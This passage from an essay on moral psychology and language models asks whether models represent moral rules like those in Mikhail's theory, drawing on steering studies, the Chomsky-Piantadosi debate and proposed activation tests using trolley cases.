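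Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a structured understanding of morality and do more than mimic moral language. The interventions are good evidence that the models represent moral topics and that these representations affect their answers. But recognising that a story is about loyalty or suffering requires much less than having a rule about it. This recognition belongs with the step in Mikhail's six that marks a death as a bad effect. Mikhail's rules depend on whether a harm is a means, whether the agent intended it and whether the victim consented, and none of the directions concerns these questions. The questionnaire mostly measures agreement with general statements, so steering changed the equivalent of a person's express principles.

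The researchers also think their results support the theory that morality has several separate foundations rather than harm alone. This is harder to accept, because they built one direction for each foundation from scenarios that people had already sorted into those foundations.

More surprisingly, their comparison of the paired models showed that moral concepts were already there before any instruction training, which then strengthened some and weakened others. Cheung and colleagues traced the bias towards "no" to the later training. That bias may be roughly a case of chatbot training interfering with the performance of a moral competence that models acquire from text. But developers also train chatbots to be more careful and less prejudiced, and anyone who calls this interference has already decided which principles are the model's own. Prevett's example of the man who had escaped poverty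 raised the same difficulty about people.

### Theories of usage and theories of grammar

Linguists debate whether language models can be theories of grammar. Chomsky contrasted I-language with "E-language", which is language as an external object, such as the body of sentences people produce. A model that learns from a large collection of text seems at first to be a model of E-language. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that such systems learn to match people's performance, while linguistic theories are about competence, so linguists learn little from even an excellent match.

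The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi took the opposite view in 2023, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that the models should count as real theories of language because they make precise predictions and learn to produce complex grammatical sentences without any built-in grammar, which Chomsky's followers had said was impossible. The linguist Roni Katzir replied that they are poor theories of human competence. For example, people can tell an ungrammatical sentence from an unlikely one, but Katzir argued that the models do not clearly distinguish the two.

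Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull added in the same year that the models learn languages no human child could acquire as easily as real ones. If so, the models cannot explain why human languages have the form they do. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about learning in 2024 by training small models on versions of English with unnatural rules, such as rules based on counting words. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English. This refutes the simplest form of the claim, but learning natural languages better than badly scrambled ones still falls far short of having a human grammar.

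Someone on Dupre's side would say that a language model describes what people write about right and wrong, and that no individual need have the moral system it describes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that models overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others, so their description of the public may also be skewed. Someone on Piantadosi's side would say that if the trained system sorts new cases as people do, it is a candidate theory of moral knowledge and shows that a learner can acquire moral distinctions without innate moral principles. This would count against the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, but only weakly, because the system, like Delphi, learns from far more text than any child does.

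The results of Wasson and colleagues count against a simple form of the first view, in which a language model answers each question as a randomly chosen member of a crowd would. If each member ranks the wrongs consistently, such a model should pass the mixture test, but the models passed in only 13 of 60 sets. On this evidence, a language model that answers without reasoning resembles neither one person with a settled ranking nor a crowd of such people.

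The case for treating models as theories is also weaker in ethics than in grammar. Nearly every sentence is a product of its writer's grammar, so a model that predicts text has to get the grammar right. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in print, but wrongful acts are common in novels and newspapers, so how often an act is described doesn't show whether people think it wrong. Models have to learn that from comments on the act, which are mostly explicit principles and reasons in sermons, advice columns and online arguments. They therefore learn grammar from samples of people's competence, but they learn morality largely from people's descriptions of their moral competence, which the trolley experiments suggest are often incomplete or wrong.

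### What would show that a model has a person's rules

Several impressive results could come from a model with no rules like ours.

| Result | How a model could produce it without a person's rules |
|---|---|
| It agrees with most people on well-known dilemmas | Repeating published answers |
| It explains a verdict by a sound principle | Repeating published commentary |
| Its average ranking of wrongs matches people's | Responding to severity, once averaging removes its errors |
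| Its activations separate moral topics | Recognising the subject of a text |

Better evidence would come from new stories in which the rules people seem to follow and rival rules give different answers. Suppose a model, like Greene's participants, judged muscular force to be worse mainly when the harm was a means. If it did so in unfamiliar settings, kept to the pattern when researchers swapped labels and word order, and had trouble with the same cases people do, its judgments would be hard to explain as memorised verdicts. Shared mistakes would matter as much as shared successes, because a system built to give the best answer would not be expected to make the mistakes people make.

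That would still be evidence from outputs, and Nichols's example of two separate systems that jointly mimic double effect applies to machines too. Researchers who study models have an advantage over psychologists, because they can look for the intermediate steps and change them. They could search a model's activations for a state that represents whether the agent needs the harm to reach his goal, using stories about kitchens and football as well as trolleys. If they found one, they could alter it while the model read about Ned, so that the model processed the collision as a by-product. A model that follows something like Mikhail's rules should then approve of Ned about as often as of Oscar, while still reporting correctly that the trolley hits the man and that five people escape. If the verdict stayed the same, or if the model lost track of the story, the state was not playing the role that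 the rule requires.

A model might pass a test of the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a by-product but fail similar tests for consent or omissions, so researchers would have to test each rule separately. A model that passed every test would have a good claim to descriptive adequacy. To learn how children acquire the same rules, researchers would have to train a model on roughly what a child hears, then check whether it could also learn moralities that no child could learn if nativists are right.
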